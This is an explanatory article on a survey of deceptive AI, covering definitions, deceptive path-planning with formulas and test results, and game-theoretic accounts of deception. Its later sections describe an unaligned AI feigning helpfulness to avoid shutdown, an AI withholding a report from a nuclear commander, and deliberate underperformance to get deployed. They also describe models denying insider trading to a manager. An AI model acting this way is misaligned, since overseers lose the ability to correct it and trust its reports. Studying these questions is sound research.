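# "Characterising Deception in AI: A Survey" by Masters, Smith, Sonenberg and Kirley

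## What the survey is and what it counts as deception

"Characterising Deception in AI: A Survey" is a paper by Peta Masters, Wally Smith, Liz Sonenberg and Michael Kirley about artificial systems that mislead people or one another. Several branches of artificial intelligence study such systems, mostly separately. Security engineers write software that feeds false information to intruders, roboticists worry about machines that seem to care for their owners, and planning researchers design agents that hide where they are going. Masters and colleagues sorted this research into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing.

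Masters and colleagues presented the survey in August 2020 at DeceptECAI, the first International Workshop on Deceptive AI, which ran online alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Sonenberg was one of the workshop's four organisers. Their call for papers opened with the sentence "There is no dominant theory of deception", and the first question on their list was what type of machine behaviour should count as deceptive. A year later, Masters organised the second workshop, DeceptAI, with Stefan Sarkadi and Ben Wright, and then helped to edit the papers from both. The field was still small when the survey appeared. The two workshops received only 16 submissions, and the editors accepted 12 of them, including the survey, for *Deceptive AI* (Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues, 2021), volume 1296 of Springer's series Communications in Computer and Information Science.

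Masters was an actor and writer before turning to computer science. Masters's doctoral thesis dealt with goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far, and with deception in path-planning. Masters then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Melbourne, working on deceptive AI in the context of magic. Smith shared the interest in magic, and the recording site Underline (2020) lists a talk by Smith on what stage magic can teach about deceptive behaviour alongside the survey's talk. Conjurers and path-planners both want to know how deception works and spend little time on whether it is wrong.

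### The prediction of 2000

The survey's abstract begins with a prediction, made in 2000, that artificial agents would inevitably become deceptive. The abstract doesn't name the source of the prediction, but the date and claim fit Cristiano Castelfranchi's article *Artificial liars* (2000), subtitled "Why computers will (necessarily) deceive us and each other".

The argument starts with the tasks people delegate to software agents, many of which already involve a competent human misleading somebody. Castelfranchi gave several examples in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, an extended abstract of the same argument. A database with confidential records may have to give an unauthorised user wrong answers and cover stories, since a flat refusal can reveal that there is something to hide. A shopping agent in an online auction should not bid everything its owner would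 be willing to pay. A personal assistant might mislead its own user to protect the user's interests against short-term preferences, much as a doctor says little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient. Castelfranchi expected fraud and sabotage too, but the argument relies mostly on the benign cases, because they give well-meaning designers a reason to build agents that deceive.

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) draw three forms of deception from Castelfranchi's work: an agent can deceive others on behalf of the person it serves, deceive on its own initiative, or deceive the person it serves.

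"Necessarily" is a strong word for this. The auction is probably the weakest example, because whoever runs a market can sometimes choose rules that make an honest bid the most profitable one. Castelfranchi recognised this and asked which mechanisms might remove the incentive to lie. Deception is harder to avoid in the database example, since the purpose of the cover story is to keep a secret. It is also unclear whether a low bid deceives anybody, which depends on what counts as deception.

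### The intentional definition

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, objects that this is far too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. Many philosophers therefore prefer a definition that requires intent. In Thomas Carson's version, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

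Each part of that sentence removes some cases:

- *Intentionally.* Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting C. S. Lewis. She has misled him, but by accident.
- *Causing.* Someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to trap a thief. If the thief never notices, the trick has failed and nobody has deceived anybody.
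- *A false belief.* Someone hides part of the newspaper so that a housemate will not read about a distant earthquake. The housemate is now ignorant of the earthquake but not mistaken about it.
- *That the deceiver does not believe to be true.* Steffi sincerely thinks there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul so. She is simply wrong.

The traditional wording of the last clause required the deceiver to know or believe that the claim was false. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This is deception under Carson's wording but not under the older one. Mahon is not convinced that the change is needed. His own definition also covers sustaining a false belief, and it requires the deceiver to work by producing evidence. Drugging a friend to make him believe in vampires is therefore not deception, but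 convincing him by writing a fraudulent book about vampires and letting him read it is.

None of these definitions requires the deceiver to say anything. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and a speaker can deceive with a true sentence that invites a false conclusion. The target need not be the person addressed, as when someone stages a telephone call to mislead an eavesdropper. So the intentional definition could already cover a robot that takes a misleading route to its destination, if the robot has intentions and beliefs.

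### Bell and Whaley's theory

In their book *Cheating*, the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley complain that moral disapproval had kept soldiers and scholars from figuring out how deception works, and that only magicians had developed even a primitive theory of it. They define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality", which does not mention intention. They sort animals and generals into the same categories, though they note that a chameleon does not think about changing colour.

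According to Masters et al., reality can be distorted in only two ways. Dissimulation is deceiving by hiding something real, and simulation is deceiving by showing something false. Each has three tactics.

| Tactic | What the deceiver does | In nature | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (dissimulation) | Blends the real thing into its surroundings | A polar bear against snow | A Soviet submarine sails directly under a merchant ship, whose noise covers its own |
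| Repackaging (dissimulation) | Makes the real thing look like something else | An insect that looks like a stick | A cheat paints a fast black horse to pass as a slow white one |
| Dazzling (dissimulation) | Confuses an observer who already knows the thing is there | An octopus shoots out ink | General Patton's planners send movement orders to five "Third Armies", four of them fictitious |
| Mimicking (simulation) | Copies features of something real | A bird lays an egg that matches those of its host | A hunter blows a duck call |
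| Inventing (simulation) | Makes a false thing from scratch | An anglerfish dangles an imitation of a small fish | An army sets out rubber tanks |
| Decoying (simulation) | Draws attention away from the real thing | A bird feigns injury to lead a predator from its nest | A quarterback looks left and runs right |

Bell and Whaley add that simulation always involves some hiding, while dissimulation almost never involves showing. A rubber tank hides the fact that there is no tank, but a submarine hiding under a freighter displays nothing. The six tactics are harder to separate than they look in the table. Bell and Whaley classify a disguise by its purpose, even when no mind chose it. A stick insect and a praying mantis both resemble sticks, but they put the insect under repackaging because it wants to be left alone, and the mantis under mimicking because it uses the likeness to lure prey.

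This makes the scheme easy to apply to machines. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) uses the six tactics to describe ways of defending a network, and repackaging includes hopping between network addresses. *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses them to label the conduct of AI agents in a setting where some agents secretly kill others, and applying the labels doesn't require settling what an agent believes. An agent that checks for witnesses before a kill is masking, and one that pretends to be busy with a routine task is repackaging.

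### Why computer scientists widened the definition

The survey's abstract does not define deception. The best guide to how Masters and colleagues think about it is another 2021 paper, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, which Masters co-authored. In it, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn from rewards while concealing which rewards they are after. Their theory section begins with psychologists, who broadly treat deception as a pejorative term for fostering or maintaining false beliefs in other minds. They write that computer science had to widen this definition because machines have no beliefs in the ordinary sense and because deception often benefits the deceived as well as the deceiver. They then turn to Bell and Whaley's definition, which they call non-judgemental.

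Under Carson's definition, a machine without beliefs trivially meets the condition that the deceiver not believe the claim, but it also cannot intend anything, so it never deceives. If the target is also a program, it may not hold a false belief. Heather Roff, in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, explains that intent would require the agent to have a theory of mind, that is, some understanding of itself and an ability to reason about what others want and intend. One solution is to attribute the intention to a human who uses the machine as a tool. This works well for a forged video, but badly for a companion robot whose owner comes to think that it loves her when nobody planned for her to think so. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics*, argue that such a person is still being deceived, in reply to Sorell and Draper, who had insisted on the intentional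 creation of false beliefs.

The argument from benefit is weaker than it looks, at least against the philosophers, because neither Carson's nor Mahon's definition requires the target to be harmed. In Roff's example, a robot butler answers "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks. If the butler had a mind, it could deceive him under either definition. Benefit to the target does count against the disapproval built into the everyday word. It also fits poorly with Bell and Whaley's view that the advantage goes to the cheater. Liu and colleagues quote Bell and Whaley's definition as "the distortion of perceived reality", without "advantageous", and this wider version can include the butler's kind answer.

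The survey also counts leaving someone unsure as deception, even if they believe nothing false. It does not list this among its reasons for widening the definition, though it may matter more than either of them. Liu and colleagues describe a driver in Paris with three possible destinations, who takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. Someone watching the car cannot tell where it is going, but need not believe anything false. Mahon doubts that leaving a person ignorant is deception at all, and even Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, two philosophers who do count it, concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not use the word for hiding the truth. Bell and Whaley, however, treat hiding as half of deception. A strict definition that requires a false belief would exclude much of the research on agents that conceal their goals, including some of Masters's own.

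Sarkadi, Mei and Awad later credited Masters and co-authors with the view that today's deceptive AI has more to do with human perception than with the intentions of AI agents, which are often missing. They were probably referring to the survey.

### Whether the wide definition is too wide

Counting every distortion of perceived reality as deception would bring back the problem with the dictionary definition. It would include the white object in red light, a weather forecast that turns out wrong, and almost any long answer from a chatbot, since some reader will take something false from it. A definition that doesn't distinguish mistakes from fraud is little help to someone trying to detect fraud.

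*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as camouflage. An image generator trained against a second network that tries to spot fakes belongs at this level, because it is always "tricking" that network without ever deciding to. Innate or learned habits come next, and tactical deception is at the top. An agent deceives tactically if, for example, it does badly on a test on purpose because it reasons that a poor score will get it deployed. The detectors the paper discusses are meant only for tactical deception.

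If Masters and colleagues had required intention, they would have had to decide whether each AI system they surveyed had a mind. In 2021 the answer would usually have been no, so the definition would have excluded most cases of machines fooling people. Later writers have mostly kept the definition functional, stating it in terms of behaviour and its effects without assuming human-like mental states. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A larger survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), takes its formal definition from the theory of animal signals. Both definitions are narrower than "distortion of perceived reality", which also covers one-off errors and tricks of the light that benefit no one.

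It seems sensible to define deception broadly and mark the important distinction within that category. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) does this for language models. It counts both fabricated facts and deliberate lies as deception, but classifies the first as behavioural and the second as goal-directed.

Whether Castelfranchi's prediction has been fulfilled also depends on the definition. Under the wide definition it was very likely to come true, since a machine can deceive with no more thought than a chameleon. But Castelfranchi wrote that computers would deceive "purposively", which is a much harder standard to meet. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad think research systems have met it. They cite agents that model what their targets believe and plan around it, and a study in which a machine's arguments deceived human adults.

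## The five categories of deceptive AI

The survey's abstract names its five categories after human traits: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. It doesn't define them. A later paper defines calculating, but the meanings of the other four have to be inferred mainly from their names. The examples below fit the names but don't come from the survey.

### What the names suggest

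An imitating machine passes for something it is not, usually a person. Its target may think that a human is typing the replies, or that a robot has feelings. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging computers by whether they could deceive human judges into taking them for people, and Natale argues that AI scientists went on to build knowledge about users into their systems. Chatbots and companion robots both belong in this category. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) divides this kind of deception into levels, which seems sensible, since a robot with a friendly voice differs greatly from a program that denies being a program.

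In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues also name kinds of deception after human types, including the mimic. But their mimics are language models that repeat the common mistakes and biases of their training data. A model can do that without hiding that it is a machine, so it wouldn't be imitating in Turing's sense.

Obfuscation leaves the target unsure what the deceiver is after. Research on privacy in planning belongs in this category. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) discusses an experiment by Root and colleagues in which drones have to scout a road without revealing which road matters. The system picks the real route, then sends drones over it and every other road that could carry military traffic. Even a defender who sees every flight has to treat all the routes as equally likely.

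Tricking suggests something more specific, where the deceiver leads the target to a particular false belief, as in stage magic. *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) takes from the literature on conjuring a distinction between the method, which makes the trick work, and the effect, which is what the audience comes to believe. Misdirection draws attention away from the method and towards the effect. A magician can do the secret work before the trick seems to have started, or take an object out of a pocket as an excuse for leaving another one in it. Everything may happen in plain view of people who know they are about to be fooled. Among machines, the closest case may be Shim and Arkin's robot squirrels, which visit empty food caches when they detect a competitor watching. They kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not deceive.

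A calculating deceiver knows more about the environment than its opponent and exploits that knowledge. This definition comes from *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023), which gives the example of a security system that steers a thief into a trap by controlling doors that the thief thinks open at random. The knowledge has to be about the environment because nearly every deceiver knows something that the target doesn't. If any private knowledge counted, such as a driver's knowledge of their own secret destination, calculating would include most of the other categories.

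Reframing is the hardest of the five category names to interpret. It most naturally means leading a target to draw the wrong conclusion from true information. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a computer-controlled game character whose deception was 95.8% misdirection by true statements and selective framing. The rest was outright fabrication. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) mentions another possibility in discussing explainable AI, that a system might explain a decision by giving a reason people will accept instead of the real one.

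### How a deceptive route works

Path-planning is the best example of deception worked out exactly, because there it can be measured by distance. Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy has to arrive eventually, and the observer sees every move, so the deception always ends. The planner tries to make it end as close to the destination as possible.

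The observer assumes that travellers don't waste effort. For each possible destination it works out the cost of the cheapest route from where the convoy is now, and subtracts the cost of the cheapest route from where the convoy started:

score = (cost still to go) − (cost from the start)

The lower the score, the more likely the destination. If the convoy has driven six steps and a destination's score is −6, every step has been progress towards it. If the score is 0, the convoy is no closer than when it set out. The formula doesn't include the route taken so far, so two convoys that started from the same place and are now at the same crossroads get the same scores, even if one drove straight there and the other went round in circles.

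A step is deceptive if the observer considers some other destination at least as likely as the real one. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on the route, after which the observer always considers the real destination the most likely.

Suppose the real destination and a decoy are each 10 steps from the start and 8 steps from each other. The convoy drives to the decoy first and then to the real destination, 18 steps in all.

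| Steps driven | Left to real destination | Left to decoy | Score of real destination | Score of decoy | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 10 (at the decoy) | 8 | 0 | −2 | −10 | Decoy |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | −4 | −8 | Decoy |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | −6 | −6 | Tie |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | −7 | −5 | Real |
| 18 | 0 | 8 | −10 | −2 | Real |

The last deceptive point comes after 14 steps, with 4 to go. To get the general rule, call the distance from start to real destination *a*, from start to decoy *b*, and from decoy to real destination *c*. When *r* steps remain on the final leg, the real destination scores *r* − *a* and the decoy scores (*c* − *r*) − *b*. Setting these equal gives

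*r* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

which is the formula that Masters and Sardina derive. Here it gives (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4, as in the table.

They also prove that no route can do better than the smallest such value across all the decoys. A convoy could deceive the observer for longer by circling the decoy, but it would still give itself away at least 4 steps from the end. So they measure progress by how much closer the convoy has come to its destination, and ignore how far it has driven. At the last deceptive point in the example, it has covered 6 of the original 10 steps.

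The choice of decoy matters a lot. If the decoy were 14 steps from the start instead of 10, the formula would give 2. If it were 18 steps away, directly beyond the real destination on the same road, the formula would give 0, and the convoy could take the shortest route without revealing its destination before it stopped. A decoy on the way to the real destination is nearly useless, because the convoy shows it isn't going there as soon as it drives past.

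### Showing the false and hiding the real

Driving to the decoy is simulation, since it shows the observer a false destination. It works perfectly against the modelled observer, which keeps favouring the decoy for 4 steps after the convoy drives through it. A person would catch on sooner because, as Masters and Sardina point out, humans know a place wasn't the goal as soon as they see someone pass it without stopping.

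In dissimulation, the convoy skips the decoy and heads straight for the point where the two destinations tie, then turns towards the real one. On open flat ground, with the distances above, the tie point is about 9.2 steps from the start, so the whole trip takes about 13.2 steps instead of 18. Every point on the first leg is equally far from both destinations, so the observer can't choose between them until the convoy turns. The last deceptive point is the same as before.

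Real maps have walls and more than two destinations, and a direct route to the tie point can pass through places where the real destination briefly looks most likely. Masters and Sardina therefore tried two refinements. One steers the route towards the decoy whenever there is a choice, and the other excludes every step at which the real destination would look most likely.

They tested the strategies on 50 problems set on two video-game maps, adding three false destinations at random to each. For every problem, they computed an ordinary shortest path and four deceptive ones. They cut off each path at the distance from the goal where deception becomes impossible, and checked at intervals up to that point whether the observer was still deceived.

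| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% of the way | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Through the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the tie point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| To the tie point, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| To the tie point, avoiding revealing steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

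Simulation produced routes 74% longer than the shortest path. Routes that avoided revealing steps were only 15% longer and deceived the observer just as reliably, but the computer took about 700 times as long to find them as the simpler dissimulating routes. Masters and Sardina say the planner could save most of this time by working out the probabilities for the whole map in advance. Making the route lean towards the decoy didn't help much.

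The perfect scores are unsurprising because the planner and the test used the same kind of observer, so a route built to avoid telltale steps could hardly fail. The more informative result is that a deceptive route needn't be long. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these routes would fool a person.

### Observers who remember, learn and interfere

Masters and Sardina acknowledged that their observer is rational and doesn't expect deception. They thought this reasonable for a first encounter. Much of the later work replaces this observer with a more realistic one.

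Masters and colleagues gave the observer human weaknesses. It carries its beliefs over from one step to the next, grows more confident when a prediction comes true, attends to only one thing at a time, and forgets. In one example, an agent zigzags between two false destinations and then arrives at a third. At the end, the standard observer gives the true destination a 49% chance, while the human-like observer gives it 4% and still gives 96% to the first place the agent seemed to be heading for. So the 4-step limit in the example above applies only to an observer that judges each position afresh.

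That observer is probably too stubborn, since most people would change their minds if they saw the agent stop somewhere else. Masters and colleagues applied the model to MindTrails, a board game designed to allow the kinds of deception magicians use. After two turns, the model rated a false goal more likely than the true one, at 30% to 16%. This was a calculation, and they had not yet run a formal experiment. However, *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) reports a user study in which a simulated robot deceived people over several encounters, and did so better than one that picked its deceptive strategies at random. Most participants said they found it entertaining.

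*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (2023), by Price, Pereira and colleagues including Masters, presents methods for planning problems in general, not only those set on maps. It scores a plan by how much deception it achieves for its cost.

In all of this work the observer only watches, but in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) it can also place an obstacle at one of several points. It chooses the point where it expects the obstacle to delay the agent most. The observer's beliefs now matter to the agent only insofar as they affect where the obstacle goes.

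Suttle and colleagues built one planning method for ambiguity, which keeps the observer's expected success low, and another for exaggeration, their word for feinting towards a decoy, which keeps the observer's actual success low. Suppose an agent is heading left, and the observer can block either the left road or the right one. A block delays the agent by 6 steps if it is on the agent's road and has no effect otherwise. Ambiguity leaves the observer undecided, so it expects to cause a delay of 3 steps whichever road it blocks. Exaggeration might make the observer 80% sure that the agent is going right. It then blocks the right road, expecting to cause a delay of 4.8 steps, but causes none.

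They compared these methods with older ones on two small grids. On the first, the older methods mostly returned the shortest path and deceived nobody. On the second, the older methods made detours to confuse the observer about destinations it couldn't obstruct. The new methods did best when the obstacle appeared while both the observer's beliefs and the agent's costs were especially sensitive, which was during steps 1 to 5 on one grid and 19 to 30 on the other. Even then, an older ambiguity method overtook them after step 26 on the second grid. Outside those periods the results were mixed. The useful period seems to depend heavily on the layout, and they tested only two grids.

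An observer can also learn from experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cash trucks that criminals watch repeatedly. In each round, the observer sees the first part of a route and guesses the destination. It then learns the full route and the true destination, and uses them to update a neural network. Deceptive methods designed for a single trip perform much worse here, because the observer learns to recognise their detours. Adjusting the route after each round helps, but the agent is always responding to an observer that has already improved.

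Cao and colleagues therefore train the agent at two levels. It adjusts its behaviour after every round, and after a batch of rounds it also revises the starting point for those adjustments, so that it can adapt faster to the observer's next change. In their grid-world tests, this kept deception high without making the routes much less efficient. However, the agent has the large advantage of seeing the observer's predictions after each round, which real criminals are unlikely to share. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) covers observers who watch only some of the time.

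### Whether the categories overlap

One system can fall into two categories. The same planner, using the same observer model, can produce an ambiguous route, which is obfuscating, or a route through a decoy, which looks more like a trick. Cates and colleagues call their door-controlling defender calculating, but it passes off deliberate choices as chance, which could just as well count as tricking. A chatbot that passed for a person while steering the conversation with true statements would be both imitating and reframing. This overlap would be a problem for anyone who wanted to count incidents of deception and assign each to one category, but it is not a serious problem for a survey, which has to group research that people did for different reasons.

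The categories overlap partly because their names don't all describe the same kind of thing. In the magicians' terms, reframing is a method, a way of presenting facts. Obfuscating could be either a method or its effect, the target's uncertainty. Calculating, as Cates and colleagues define it, is neither, because it depends on an advantage the deceiver has before it acts. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues for classifying by mechanism, on the grounds that a scheme based on whether a system says false things would have missed the paper's own game character entirely.

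Another option is to use several schemes at once. *Lies We Can See* classifies deception by Whaley's tactics, by the purpose of the behaviour, and by how the agents manipulate information in speech. Pretending to do a routine task is repackaging under Whaley's tactics, and so dissimulation, but the scheme based on purpose classes it as a "false image", which sounds like simulation. Both labels are reasonable, because the pretence shows a false activity in order to hide a real intention.

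According to Masters and colleagues, Whaley held that every strategic deception involves both simulation and dissimulation, a stronger claim than the one in *Cheating*. For example, hiding coins in a jar also suggests that there is no money in the house. If Whaley was right, the main weakness of sorting deception into these two categories alone is that every strategic deception belongs to both, so the categories can't distinguish one from another.

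The five categories are less tidy than simulation and dissimulation, but more useful for deciding what to do about a deceptive system. Labelling a chatbot as a machine would counter much imitation but would do nothing about a convoy's deceptive route. More surveillance might defeat some obfuscation, though it wouldn't have helped the defender watching the drones. Fact-checking can catch a lie but not true statements arranged to mislead. Simulation and dissimulation are better for designing a deception, and the calculation of the deceptive route relies on them, but they are little help in predicting which of these defences would work.

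## How game theory and causal models define deception

The five categories sort examples of deception but don't give a test for whether a particular system is deceptive. Several researchers have looked for such a test in game theory, because deception involves at least two players and depends on what each of them knows.

### Games with hidden information

In a signalling game, one player knows its own type, such as strong or weak, and the other has to infer it from the first player's action. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) distinguishes separating equilibria, where each hidden state produces a different message, from pooling equilibria, where the message is always the same and reveals nothing. A deception game is a zero-sum game in which the deceiver can distort a signal. In Baston and Bostock's version (*Deception games*, 1988), one player sees a list of random numbers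 and shows the other a list in which only some of the numbers have to be genuine. In a hypergame, the players may disagree about which game they are playing. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (*A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, 2025) give the example of rock-paper-scissors where one player doesn't realise that scissors is allowed.

Deception can happen in these settings, but they don't define it. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) says a sender deceives by sending a message that leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. Deception therefore doesn't require lying, and a lie deceives nobody if the receiver ignores every message. The definition of deception requires the sender to have a model of how the receiver will interpret messages. An economist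 can write the receiver's beliefs down as probabilities, but it is much less clear where to find them in a machine.

### The incentive to deceive

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, avoid mentioning beliefs. They use causal games, which represent a game as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs (utilities). Some arrows show what influences what, and others show what a player can see when it decides. To test whether a player's ignorance of a fact affects its decision, a researcher can add an arrow that lets the player see that fact and work out whether it would act differently.

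Their main example is the shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with human preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability. The AI knows which, but the human doesn't. The AI first decides whether to help humans (D_S = 1) or not (D_S = −1). The human sees this decision and either leaves the AI running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = −1). The payoffs are:

AI: V·D_S + 10·D_T

H: V·D_T

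An aligned AI likes helping and an unaligned one doesn't, but both care ten times as much about staying on. The human wants to keep aligned AIs and shut down unaligned ones.

If the AI is honest and helps only when aligned, the human's best policy is to shut down any AI that doesn't help. The AI then gets 11 if aligned and −9 if unaligned, an average of 1, while the human always gets 1. Against this human, the AI does better by always helping. It then gets 11 or 9, an average of 10, and the human's average drops to 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The human is indifferent between keeping the AI and shutting it down, since helping no longer reveals whether the AI is aligned and both choices earn 0 on average.

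Ward and colleagues build their definition in three steps:

1. *Influence.* The AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision if some worse policy for the AI would lead the human, responding as well as possible, to decide differently. Honesty is such a policy, because the human would then shut the AI down half the time.
2. *Signalling.* The AI has an incentive to signal its type if this influence would disappear once the human could see the type directly. It would, because the human would then shut down every unaligned AI, helpful or not.
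3. *Deception.* The AI has an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the human would act differently on seeing the truth. At present the human never shuts the AI down, so this condition holds too.

They also prove that truth is best for the target if the deceiver's action affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision. The idea behind the proof is that information can't hurt a player who is free to ignore it, and a truthful signal is as good as seeing the truth.

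The condition holds in the shutdown game only because the human gets nothing from being helped. Suppose the human also gained 2 whenever the AI helped and lost 2 whenever it didn't. The human would still average 1 with an honest AI, because the gains and losses would cancel out, but would average 2 with an AI that always helped. The human would be better off deceived, because an unaligned AI would have to do useful work to keep up the pretence.

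The definition is very broad. In the SmartVault example, which Ward and colleagues adapt from Paul Christiano, an AI knows whether a diamond is still in a vault. It can report this plainly or give an accurate prediction in coordinates that no human can understand, and it earns a reward only for the coordinates. The human has to guess whether the diamond is there, and is right half the time. A plain report would have made every guess correct, and the AI's influence would vanish if the human could look inside the vault. Under the definition, the AI therefore has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from a wrong guess. "Incentive" is an odd word for this, and Ward and colleagues describe the deception as a side effect.

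In another of their examples, an AI in a nuclear command system wants to prevent launches and can withhold an intelligence report that it hasn't read. If an attack is unlikely, the human won't launch without further information, so the AI withholds the report. It has an incentive to deceive the human about something it doesn't know itself, much like Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge. Ward and colleagues note that a definition based on honesty, meaning accurately reporting what the system has observed, would leave this case out. A system could also satisfy such a definition by manipulating its own beliefs and then reporting them sincerely.

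In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a different objection to functional definitions, particularly the philosopher Brian Skyrms's. Under these definitions, some signalling counts as deceptive even though the two sides cooperate perfectly and neither exploits the other.

### Adding belief and intention

A year later, the same researchers proposed a narrower definition in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023). They start from Carson's intentional definition and replace its mental terms with tests of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, meaning it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved.

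A deceiver then deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The deceiver does not believe the claim.

They illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

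An honest signaller defends when strong and gets 3. When weak, it retreats, the target attacks, and the signaller gets 1, so it averages 2.8. If the signaller always defends, the target never attacks, and the signaller gets 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9. The target's average falls from 1 to 0.9 because it no longer attacks weak signallers, but it still does better than if it attacked everyone who defends.

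| Game | Deceiver's average if honest | Deceiver's average if deceptive | Target's average if told the truth | Target's average if deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown game | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| War game | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold. The signaller always defends to prevent an attack, since it could retreat when weak and average a payoff of 3 if the target were never going to attack. The target acts as though the signaller is strong, and would attack if it knew otherwise. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its strength.

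That last step is a little strange, because by the same test a signaller that is strong and has observed its own strength doesn't believe it is strong either. The test detects only whether behaviour responds to a fact, and belief in the ordinary sense involves much more than that.

Two further examples show what the definition excludes. In one, a submarine honestly sends another submarine the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine gets the wrong location. The first submarine meant to influence the second but not to cause this mistake, so the example fails the condition on intent. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The player has a false belief, and the umpire meant the player to accept the call, but it isn't deception because the umpire believed it too.

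The definition also excludes SmartVault. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path in the graph from the agent's decision to its own payoff. No arrow leads from the human's guess to the AI's reward, so the AI can't intend the guess. The two verdicts differ only over intent, and the other two conditions may well hold. If the human always guesses that the diamond is there, the human has a false belief by the behavioural test whenever it is gone. The AI gives coordinates whether or not the diamond is there, so it doesn't believe that the diamond is there.

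The better verdict depends on the purpose. The narrower definition makes more sense for assigning blame. Someone relying on the AI to guard a diamond would probably prefer the broader one, because the diamond is lost either way. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), which tests models with signalling games, leaves intent out of its definition because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

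Ward, MacDermott and colleagues argue that the behavioural test can still be useful. When they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" unprompted, but carried on when the user said "apple". By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

But the test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. Language models in general present this difficulty, because experimenters change what a model knows by changing its prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that such changes easily alter a model's beliefs,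 and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

A more careful experiment found mixed evidence of intent. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open-weight models play a trader who had used inside information, and measured how strongly each preferred to deny this to its manager. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other when the manager didn't already know than when the manager did. This is roughly what we would expect if the models intended to keep the manager ignorant. However, the differences shrank to 8 points and 1 point when the questions were worded negatively. In an exploratory comparison, telling the models to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when it would lose money, so they weren't simply pursuing the goal they had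 been given. Shkolnikov couldn't establish whether the deceptive objective came from the prompt, from training or from the model itself.

### Training agents not to deceive

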